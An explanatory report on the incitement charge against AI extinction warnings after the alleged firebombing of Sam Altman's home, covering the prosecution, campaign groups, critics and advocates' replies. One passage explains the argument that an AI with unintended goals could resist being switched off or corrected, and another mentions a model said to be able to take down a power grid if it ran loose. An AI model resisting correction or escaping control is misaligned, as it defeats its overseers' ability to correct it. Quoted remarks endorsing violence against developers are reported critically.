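# Whether calling AI extinction warnings incitement silences lawful safety advocacy

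## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the charge of incitement

Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and company leaders have publicly issued extinction warnings, which are statements that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or most people. In April 2026, a young man who had written about "our impending extinction" allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A White House adviser and others then said that people who issue extinction warnings had helped to incite the attack.

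People who call warnings about AI incitement often mean that alarming talk about AI pushes some listeners towards violence. US law defines incitement more narrowly, as speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. Many safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who argue publicly for limits on AI because of catastrophic risk, fear that the accusation will frighten people out of saying things they have a right to say.

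### The attack and the court case

The suspect is Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, who lived in Spring, Texas, a suburb of Houston. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he checked into a hotel near San Francisco's Union Square on 6 April. Prosecutors allege that before dawn on Friday 10 April he walked up to Altman's house, threw a Molotov cocktail that set fire to the top of a metal gate, and fled on foot.

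Less than an hour later, he reached OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). There he allegedly struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him at the scene. Nobody was hurt at either address. The federal complaint does not name the victim, but Altman and OpenAI both confirmed that they were the targets, according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026).

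Officers found more incendiary devices on Moreno-Gama, along with a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the first part of the document was titled "Your Last Warning". In it, Moreno-Gama argued against AI, called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses he believed to be theirs. He admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. He also emailed a version to staff at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

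The document therefore combined a prediction that AI threatens human survival, which many law-abiding people share, with a call to kill particular people, which the main campaign groups reject. Much of the dispute over the incitement charge concerns how far the prediction leads to such calls.

Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal government charged him with attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. (Federal firearms law covers incendiary bombs as well as guns.) California charged him with eight offences. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists them, including two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, as well as attempted arson and attempted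 criminal threats. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, said the state charges carry penalties from 19 years to life.

Neither set of charges includes terrorism. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney in San Francisco, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press reported this statement without the condition. The condition matters to safety advocates because a terrorism case would depend on Moreno-Gama's political aims, and his stated aim of stopping AI overlaps with theirs.

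The two sides in court disagree about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and that the case was "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Jenkins replied that she saw no evidence of mental illness, only someone who understood his mission and set out to complete it. This matters for the incitement charge as well as the sentence. If psychosis drove the attack, the attack is weaker evidence about how extinction warnings affect ordinary listeners. It would still be some evidence, since a person in psychosis can take the theme of a delusion from what he reads.

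In May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). In June San Francisco police were trying to identify a possible co-conspirator, a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The latest hearing reported in detail was on 8 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, under which a California court can suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence was strong enough for a trial. As far as press reports show, neither the state nor the federal case had reached a verdict by early December 2026, and Moreno-Gama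 is presumed innocent.

Gunfire was reported near the house two days after the firebomb. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* reported that a passenger in a vehicle appeared to fire a shot towards the property, while Barr (2026), in *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*, wrote that the gunfire struck the home. OpenAI said the two incidents were not connected. Axios also listed a third case, in which someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note against data centres, but said there was no clear trend of AI-related violence. People oppose AI for many reasons, and a dispute over rezoning land for a data centre, as in Indianapolis, tells us little about the effect of extinction warnings.

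### PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI

Reporters soon turned to three campaign groups with similar names. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the groups are related.

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group took its name from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants governments to halt what it calls "dangerous frontier AI", meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems, until developers can build them safely. It held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since grown into an international network of local chapters.

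PauseAI US, a separate organisation, lobbies Congress and holds lawful demonstrations. Its founder and executive director, Holly Elmore, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. When the attack happened, she was on her way to Washington for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both taken part in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024 as a breakaway group. They wanted to use civil disobedience, in which protesters openly break the law and accept the consequences, but PauseAI rules that out. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Stop AI also wants a permanent ban on AI that would surpass humans, instead of a pause. Its members protested at OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In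 early December 2025 he was in San Francisco County Jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Kirchner had by then disappeared, after an alleged assault on another of the group's leaders and reported threats that led OpenAI to lock down its offices. Stop AI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its present leaders are committed to nonviolence.

Law-breaking protest has continued since the attack. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported in August that Wynd Kaufmyn had gone to jail after locking OpenAI's doors, in a story tagged "StopAI protest". Kaufmyn and Reichstadter both got into trouble for what they did at a company's door, not for predicting extinction.

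| Group | Founded | Main demand | Position on breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023, by Joep Meindertsma | International pause on the most advanced AI | Rejects it |
| PauseAI US | Led by its founder, Holly Elmore | The same pause, pursued mainly through Congress | Rejects it |
| Stop AI | 2024, by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | Permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans | Accepts nonviolent civil disobedience |

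All three groups forbid violence, and PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack. They said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, although he had joined each group's public online forum. Elmore told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the association. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, said some members had become anxious about being linked to the attack. She thought nonviolent organising now mattered more, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". The Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said violence and intimidation "have no place" in the debate about AI.

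### What an extinction warning claims

People who warn of extinction from AI usually argue that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and that nobody yet knows how to make sure such a system will pursue the goals its makers intend. They argue that a system with other goals could have reason to resist being switched off or corrected, and that if it were capable enough, people might be unable to stop it. Some warnings concern a different danger, such as a person using AI to design a pathogen.

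The warnings vary widely in strength. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no estimate of the size of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who study AI risk, went much further in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Moreno-Gama's phrase "our impending extinction" is stronger still, because it drops the "if" and describes extinction as already on its way.

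Heads of AI companies have issued extinction warnings themselves. Altman signed the 2023 statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In 2015, the year he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Hours after the attack, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This history makes the incitement charge awkward to apply, because if the content of an extinction warning incites violence, Altman's own warnings would too. A critic can reply that tone, certainty and repetition matter more than content, or that a chief executive reaches a different audience from an activist, but either claim would need evidence.

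### What a chilling effect is

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear punishment, investigation or social consequences. Suppose a tenant drafts an accurate online review about the mould in her flat, then learns that her landlord once sued another tenant over a bad review. She would probably win such a case, but she cannot afford a lawyer, so she deletes the draft. No court or official has acted against her, but other renters never see the warning and have no way of knowing that it is missing.

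Some silence is not a chilling effect. A person who stops sending death threats for fear of the police has given up unlawful speech, as the law intends. A researcher might also be persuaded by Altman's appeal that "we are all going to die" overstated her view, and write "there is a serious risk" from then on. Another might still fully believe the stronger sentence but drop it because she dreads the reaction, which would be a chilling effect. Both would publish the same milder words, so a chilling effect is hard to measure from published statements alone.

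For safety advocates the fear could come from three places.

An advocate may worry that a prosecutor will treat a warning as incitement or as a true threat, which in law is a statement that conveys a serious intent to commit unlawful violence against someone. Officials gave little reason for this fear when they announced the charges against Moreno-Gama. They condemned violence and "acts of destruction", and accused nobody of a crime for warning about AI. But people who are unsure what the law allows may avoid saying things that are lawful, and few campaigners have a lawyer to consult.

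*Fear of investigation or lost funding.* An investigation can harm people who are never charged. Police may seize their phones, question their friends or read their private messages, and the search for the woman who phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel shows that even slight contact can attract police interest. A group that depends on one large donor could also shrink quickly if that donor were scared off. The Future of Life Institute is unlikely to be, since it issues grave warnings about AI itself, but a university or a general-purpose foundation might be more cautious.

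Fear of blame requires no official action. An advocate may expect strangers to call her an accomplice, or colleagues to keep their distance. The anxiety Sizemore described and Elmore's complaint of a smear are examples. Both women kept campaigning, so their remarks are evidence of distress but not yet of silence. Elmore also said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. That could be self-censorship, or the ordinary discipline of a group that wants to persuade Congress.

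The fear of prosecution and the fear of blame call for different remedies. A clear court ruling that the Constitution protects extinction warnings would greatly ease the fear of prosecution, but it would do little about blame, because blaming safety advocates is usually protected speech too.

### The question and two answers

Some people think extinction warnings share the blame for violence, so calling them incitement is fair criticism, and they would welcome it if it made advocates choose their words more carefully. Others argue that the charge makes people answer for a stranger's crime and silences lawful warnings from researchers and campaigners, so the public will hear less about a danger that, if real, concerns everyone. Both could be partly right, because warnings might raise the risk of violence slightly while the charge still silences many people whose words would never have hurt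 anyone.

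## The case that extinction warnings share the blame for violence

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers" should take a serious look at "what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* reported both the post and a milder appeal from Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney prosecuting Moreno-Gama, who asked the country to reflect on its "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI.

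Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'* that Lehane complained of two extremes, people who promise everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beachside home and "doomers" with "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity".

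Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made this argument before anyone attacked Altman's home. She wrote *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* for Techdirt after Sam Kirchner's reported threats led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025. In April she told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise "young, anxious followers, looking for purpose", "even without explicit calls for violence". She granted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

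Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, gives the fullest account of how extinction warnings might contribute to violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who think the world is about to end will tolerate more risk, and so become readier to support or commit extreme acts. She draws comparisons with other movements that have used apocalyptic ideas. The Islamic State used apocalyptic prophecy to justify its brutality and hurry its followers into action, and some white supremacists commit violence to speed up the collapse of the existing order.

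None of the four accuses safety advocates of a crime, and Krishnan seems to use "incite" in its everyday sense, not its legal one. But people who call the warnings incitement often treat three claims as one: that warnings caused this attack, that violence follows logically from believing them, and that speakers should choose milder words because some listeners are unstable. Each needs different evidence. Several safety advocates, for example, think speakers should take care with unstable listeners but don't think warnings caused the attack.

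### Whether warnings caused this attack

The causal claim describes a listener who goes through four steps:

1. He comes to believe that AI will soon kill him and everyone he loves.
2. He blames particular people, such as the heads of AI companies.
3. He decides that votes, petitions and laws will not stop them in time.
4. He concludes that attacking them is self-defence, or defence of everyone else.

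There is good evidence that extinction warnings gave Moreno-Gama the belief. Longview, which makes the podcast *The Last Invention*, interviewed him in late January, less than three months before the attack. He said that what "really got me into it" was the arguments of people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who campaigns against superintelligence. He thought the other side mostly lacked good responses. His viewing habits alone would prove little, since a person who is already frightened may seek out frightening material, but he credits the arguments himself. By December 2025 he was writing on PauseAI's public server that "we are close to midnight".

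Many extinction warnings accuse nobody, which makes blame harder to trace. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, for example, names no company or person. Some campaigners have gone much further, as Weiss-Blatt shows in Techdirt. Stop AI described its protests as an attempt to slow OpenAI down in its "attempted murder of everyone". Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, said on a podcast in 2024 that he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. That September his fellow co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, wrote that if people took precautions against AI developers in proportion to the danger, many of those developers "would have a bullet put through their head".

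Moreno-Gama's writing has a similar villain. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes his Substack essay "A Eulogy for Man", where he wrote that humanity was building its own conqueror because "a few insecure men at the top decided so". He had joined Stop AI's forum as well as PauseAI's, so he could have picked up the idea there. Nobody has shown that he did, and he could easily have arrived at it alone.

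*From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, a RealClearMarkets opinion piece by the retired soldier Wes Martin, quotes Moreno-Gama as saying in the podcast interview that "we need to exhaust all our peaceful means" first. So in January he accepted that peaceful means came before violence. No published evidence explains why he would have thought by April that those means had run out. Extinction warnings could have contributed, since a short deadline leaves little time to pass a law.

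Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, suggests another cause of the attack, the impression that rich people are keeping regulation from being considered. He notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $50 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation and the candidates who support it. Wright sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight than that impression in explaining the attack. He more or less admits that he is guessing about a stranger's mind, and the claim that the warnings made Moreno-Gama despair of politics is also a guess.

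The case most needs evidence that warnings lead to violence. When the podcast Longview asked Moreno-Gama whether people should stop extinction by whatever means necessary, he paused and said "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much of a dent. But he had already told one of the podcast's reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024. Moreno-Gama said he disagreed with what Mangione did but found it interesting that "a lot of people were able to excuse it".

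So at least part of the idea came from outside the AI debate, as did public anger. *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) describes a much broader hostility to AI, over jobs, data centres, its use in war and the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots. That hostility poorly explains Moreno-Gama's motive, because his writing is about extinction. It better explains why strangers cheered him on Instagram and TikTok, and a young man who had noticed the public excusing Mangione might have expected some approval.

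His history fits Weiss-Blatt's description of a follower looking for purpose. As a preteen he watched the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and fought with people in comment sections, then became a fan of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and later found videos about AI risk. But this history also makes it easier to imagine him taking up some other cause. Extinction warnings likely gave him a reason and a target, but there is little evidence that they made him willing to kill. His lawyer's account of a mental health crisis, if true, would explain that differently.

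Critics also cite Kirchner, whose case perhaps fits their argument better because he stated most of its steps himself. On the day he disappeared, a press release quoted him as saying that letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. Martin cites a report in The Atlantic that Kirchner had told a fellow leader "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". But the assault his group alleges happened during a quarrel over access to its funds, and he is not known to have attacked any AI company.

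Abrams also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group whose leader came out of an online community where fear of AI is common. Investigators have linked the group to six deaths, but the victims include a California landlord and a US Border Patrol agent, so it is a weak example of violence to stop AI. A handful of cases cannot show whether warnings raise the rate of violence; that question requires studies of rhetoric and violence.

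### Whether violence follows from the belief

In a second post, Krishnan called the attack "the logical outcome" of the message of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose title he misquoted as "If we build it everyone dies". If he is right, anyone who took the warning seriously would have a reason to do the same, so it hardly matters what Moreno-Gama watched or how ill he was.

Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that many safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge an act by its overall consequences. On this view, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so even a modest probability of extinction could justify a great deal. Believers would try petitions and lobbying first, but if those failed and the companies carried on, they would have no reason left to hold back. The writer concludes that the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action" and demands to know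 what its leaders would do if democracy proved too slow. He accepts that their condemnations of violence seem sincere, but does not think they answer the question.

Others use the argument to accuse advocates of hypocrisy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and thinks it may well kill everyone, collected many examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person told advocates to "have the courage of your convictions" or shut up. Another asked Elmore why she did not "go bomb a data center" if stopping AI was so important.

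The argument needs two premises that no extinction warning contains: that a good enough end justifies any means, and that violence would make extinction less likely. Yudkowsky replies in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that violence does not follow from the belief. But bad arguments often persuade people, and a frightened 20-year-old may reason his way to violence even if the inference is invalid. This form of Krishnan's point is more defensible, though it is a claim about causes rather than logic, so it needs causal evidence. It also applies to people who tell believers that they must either attack someone or admit to being frauds, since they teach the same inference to the same audience.

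The logical claim puts the most pressure on lawful speech, because if the belief itself leads to violence, no wording can make an extinction warning safe, and the only remedy is to stop issuing such warnings. Some people said they should stop. Mowshowitz quotes a post by Shoshana Weissmann saying that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence, and that "it has to stop".

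### Whether speakers should choose milder words

Asking advocates to use milder words is a much smaller demand, and some of them agree with it. Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that blaming the AI safety community for the attack was not appropriate, but that people can misread "arguments about stakes this high" as a justification for extreme action. He wanted preventing radicalisation to be "an active, ongoing effort".

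This position assumes only that some listeners are unstable, that wording affects them, and that speakers lose little by choosing better wording, so it does not depend on what caused the attack on Altman's home. Wright defends it on moral grounds. He thinks that speakers are not morally responsible for what strangers do with words never meant to encourage violence, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he also thinks it is legitimate to argue that some lawful speech makes violence more likely, because conscientious people can then adjust what they say.

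How much advocates would lose by moderating their language depends on which words they give up. Mowshowitz wants his own side to stop calling people at AI companies "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that they "brought this on themselves" or that violence is the "inevitable result" of failing to stop them, even when the speaker thinks the words are accurate. He would keep "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" for anyone who believes it, along with numerical estimates of the probability of extinction, because these describe cause and effect without assigning moral blame. He roughly separates believing in the danger from blaming particular people for it, so an advocate who followed his advice could still say everything she believes about the risk.

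Other critics ask for more than that. Abrams says the narrative around AI must rest on "facts and not fear". Martin agrees that the concerns deserve discussion but wants advocates to tone down the rhetoric, and objects to people who frame every advance as a potential extinction event. That objection is reasonable for minor advances. But someone who has looked at the evidence and thinks extinction is likely believes that a frightening statement is factual, so asking her to leave out the fear may amount to asking her to misreport her opinion.

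Making warnings more specific may do more to prevent violence than making them milder. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned in a public post that AI could end humanity, and Anthropic's head of alignment quickly agreed that it might. A reporter's column in Fortune (2026) took the danger seriously but called the post vague, with no proof and nothing that the public or regulators could easily act on. She thought it more likely to create anxiety than change. If fear leads to violence partly because people despair of lawful remedies, a warning that comes with a bill to support is safer than one that offers no way to act.

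### Company leaders have said the same things

Altman himself called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" in a blog post on the afternoon of the attack, and hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes", both verbal and real. He added that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern about very high stakes, and that he welcomed good-faith debate.

The controversial passage in Altman's blog post was about journalism. A few days earlier, The New Yorker had published a long, critical profile of him based on conversations with more than 100 people. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post, in which he called the profile "incendiary" and warned that "words have power too". He wrote that someone had told him the article made things more dangerous for him, and that he now thought he had "underestimated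 the power of words and narratives".

An editor at Transformer, a newsletter about AI, objected that Altman was implying that a critical profile had caused the attack. Altman then said he regretted the wording, Wong reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*. According to The Decoder, he called "incendiary" a "bad word choice" after a "tough day". The timing also weakens the implied link, because Moreno-Gama had talked about "Luigi-ing" executives months before the profile appeared. Altman's mistake is understandable, since someone had just tried to burn his house, but it shows how quickly blame for apocalyptic rhetoric can extend to ordinary reporting.

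Several journalists replied that Altman and his rivals had inflamed the debate themselves. Altman's 2015 post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, includes a section headed "Why you should fear machine intelligence". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* recalls that he said the same year that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He later described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* adds Elon Musk's "we are summoning the demon" from 2014 and Amodei's "humanity needs to wake up" from January 2026. It also lists OpenAI's lobbying against AI laws in California and the European Union, and concludes that the call for calm sounds insincere.

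This is a damaging reply to Lehane, who speaks for one of these companies, but it is a weaker reply to the causal claim, which could be true even if the person making it is a hypocrite.

A defender of the charge might answer that executives' warnings are less dangerous because they come with reassurance. An executive typically says that AI could be catastrophic and that his company should therefore build it carefully, whereas a campaigner says that somebody must stop him, which gives the listener someone to blame. Moreno-Gama's account offers some support for this, since the people he named as drawing him in were prominent advocates of stopping or slowing AI, not the heads of the largest AI companies.

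But Moreno-Gama seems to have listened to the executives too. Martin says the manifesto quotes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", repeats his forecast that such systems could arrive as early as 2026, and cites his estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Martin also says the FBI has not released the manifesto, so he may be describing the Substack essays. Either way, a forecast from the head of an AI company may have done as much as any campaigner to convince Moreno-Gama that time was short. An alarming admission from the people building the technology also carries an authority that an activist lacks.

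Abrams answers the objection better, by accepting it. She writes that industry leaders have often led in creating apocalyptic narratives, and cites Altman, Musk, Anthropic and the investor Peter Thiel, who gave lectures in 2025 warning of a "luddite antichrist". She wants company leaders to be open about the risks but describe them soberly, and to back their words with careful development, though she doubts competition allows it. Unlike Krishnan's, her version is consistent. But she also gives up the idea that "doomers" are the culprits, since she asks the same restraint of the companies that Krishnan's post left out.

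## The case that the charge silences lawful warnings

Safety advocates who reject the incitement charge start from the claim that if a technology might kill everyone, people must be able to say so. Suppose a volcanologist tells a town that the mountain above it will probably erupt within a year. The mayor refuses to evacuate, and a frightened resident sets fire to the mayor's car. The volcanologist might regret a careless phrase, but few people would think she should have kept the forecast to herself. If she is right, her silence would lead to far more deaths than the arson could have caused, and the town can find out whether she is right only if she publishes the forecast and other scientists check it.

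A rule against statements that might lead someone to violence would apply even to true ones, so it would silence the volcanologist whether her data were good or bad. Mowshowitz quotes an online post about AI which says such a rule implies that either no new technology could ever threaten humanity's existence, or one could and nobody may mention it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published after the attack in April 2026, Yudkowsky mocks the reasoning behind such a rule. He imagines an opponent who concludes that superintelligence must be harmless, because otherwise somebody could use the danger to argue for violence, and the laws of physics never allow that. No critic has argued in quite those terms, but Weissmann demanded that the warnings stop without giving any reason to think them false.

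The rule would also apply to AI enthusiasts. Mowshowitz reports that some of them call anyone who delays AI a murderer, because it could cure diseases that kill people now, and that some have threatened or called for violence against AI's opponents. If high stakes turn a claim into incitement, a prediction that AI will cure cancer incites violence against regulators. US police and intelligence reports use "anti-tech extremism" to mean violence, or feared violence, against technology and its makers. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Few people would ask the industry to stop making such forecasts for that reason.

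Extinction warnings may still do harm. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reports that violent threats against AI companies are rising and leading to real security incidents. Critics of the charge argue that people must weigh any such harm against the value of the warnings. Yudkowsky does this by pointing to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find critical security flaws in every operating system and browser. He thinks it could have taken down the US power grid if it had run loose, and that the freedom to criticise AI matters in proportion to such dangers. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible will weigh things differently, so the dispute over the charge is partly a dispute over whether AI is dangerous.

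### Why high stakes do not make violence a good strategy

In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, answered the claim that merely talking about an extinction threat incites violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." A greater danger gives people more reason to act, but no more reason to do things that make it worse. So Krishnan's "logical outcome" follows only if attacking people would reduce the danger.

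Yudkowsky wants a law against building superintelligence and accepts that laws rest on force, but he distinguishes that force from private violence. In a well-run country, he argues, people can predict the state's force and avoid it. A taxpayer knows that if she pays her taxes, nobody will come to arrest her. The force also comes from a few sources, such as the city and the national government, whose rules most people can learn. Private violence has neither feature. Anyone might become a target, for reasons they could not have known in advance, and he thinks people are right to be frightened and offended by it.

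He then argues that private violence could not stop AI anyway:

- **People are replaceable.** If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would move to other companies.
- **So are companies.** If one went under, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed from Nvidia, which cannot make enough to meet demand.
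- **So are places.** A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in every other country.

Other causes can make progress piece by piece, as when campaigners stop one coal-fired power station and keep some carbon dioxide out of the air. But Yudkowsky thinks that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would save no one and would only delay everyone's death slightly. He adds that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones, which lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. He argues that desperation does not make violence work, just as a desperate parent cannot cure a child's terminal cancer by killing puppies.

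He thinks a treaty that applies everywhere might work. Its signatories would gather the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He compares this to nuclear weapons. Many people in 1945 feared that the spread of the bomb would end in a war that killed their families. Instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines, they built a coalition and eventually a system of treaties that greatly slowed the spread.

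Yudkowsky wrote in a 2023 article, which critics still quote against him, that such a treaty would need force behind it, including military force against a country that defied it. He sees no contradiction, because governments would announce the conditions beforehand so that everyone could comply and nobody would need to use the force. He wants Altman to fear only the law, like everybody else, and not "fire in the night". nablatheta adds in *Terrorism is bad actually* that, with no world police force, every international agreement ultimately rests on the physical power of the countries that sign it. If supporting enforcement were incitement, supporting almost any arms control treaty would be too.

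Yudkowsky's distinction between private and lawful force is stronger than his claim that violence is useless. Even people who share his concerns have criticized his analogy with killing puppies. In *Taking political violence seriously*, a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk, calls the analogy poor because killing a researcher could plausibly slow AI by frightening the others, whereas killing puppies does nothing about cancer. Pointing out that Altman is replaceable does not answer an attacker who hopes to scare his replacements.

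The evidence that violence backfires is suggestive but limited. *You can't trust violence* cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book on civil resistance, but admits that they studied movements for independence or regime change, not campaigns for a particular policy. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a reader who had reviewed research on protests was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work, but only 40 per cent confident that they harm their cause. Another reader objected that successful violent movements tend to hide their violence afterwards, and that few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence worked. Still, Yudkowsky doesn't need certainty to answer Krishnan, because violence is not the logical outcome of believing in the danger if believers have good reason to expect violence to fail.

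### The double bind

Advocates say the charge leaves them no acceptable reply. Some people call them insincere if they condemn violence, because anyone who really expected extinction would fight, and dangerous if they don't. One taunt that Mowshowitz collected called advocates cowards who "believe in nothing" because they would not be violent. Another was that expecting AI leaders to cause extinction while opposing their assassination "is not coherent".

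Suppose an advocate is writing a statement the day after the firebomb. If she writes that violence would not work, critics reply that she would support it if it did. If she adds that it is also wrong, they call the statement public relations. If she writes nothing, they treat her silence as approval. The only way to escape these criticisms is to stop saying that AI might kill everyone, so they could suppress lawful warnings even though nobody has threatened to prosecute her.

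Yudkowsky thinks some of the people who post such taunts want a violent response. He tells "impressionable young people" that if violence really helped their cause, their opponents would be afraid of it instead of daring them to try. He is guessing at motives, and some posters may only be joking or pointing out what they see as an inconsistency. He grants that the worst examples come from a few individuals and that other supporters of AI objected to them.

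His point about incentives is more persuasive. He thinks it makes sense for society to penalise a movement that seems to gain from violence, even when its leaders disown the violence, because otherwise leaders could send out assassins and then deny everything. But if the penalty is automatic, the movement's opponents gain whenever someone on its side turns violent, so they have a reason to provoke violence. He compares them to police who dislike a march and let looters join it. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, which appeared before the attack, warns that opponents could go further by staging an attack themselves and blaming safety advocates. Nothing suggests that anyone did so in Moreno-Gama's case.

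People who treat violence as the natural conclusion of the warning may also put some listeners off considering it at all. The evidence for this is one anecdote in *Taking political violence seriously*, where the LessWrong contributor describes a friend who insisted that nobody could build superintelligence. The friend felt that if he believed otherwise, he would want to kill everyone working on it, and the contributor suspected that this fear kept him from believing it.

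### "Stochastic terrorism"

Some critics go further than Krishnan and call criticism of AI stochastic terrorism. The term refers to the contested idea that hostile public speech makes it statistically likely that some listener will commit violence. Angove (2024), in *Stochastic terrorism*, describes it as influential people inspiring strangers to attack a target by demonising it. The speaker never asks for violence and could not say who will commit it.

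A pseudonymous poster called Tenobrus, whom both Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz quote with approval, objects that the term is "unfalsifiable", meaning no evidence could count against it. If an attack follows the speech, the accuser can cite it as proof. If none follows, the accuser can reply that the speech raised the odds and everyone was lucky. If the attacker never heard the speaker, the accuser can blame the general climate. A campaigner accused in this way therefore cannot disprove the charge.

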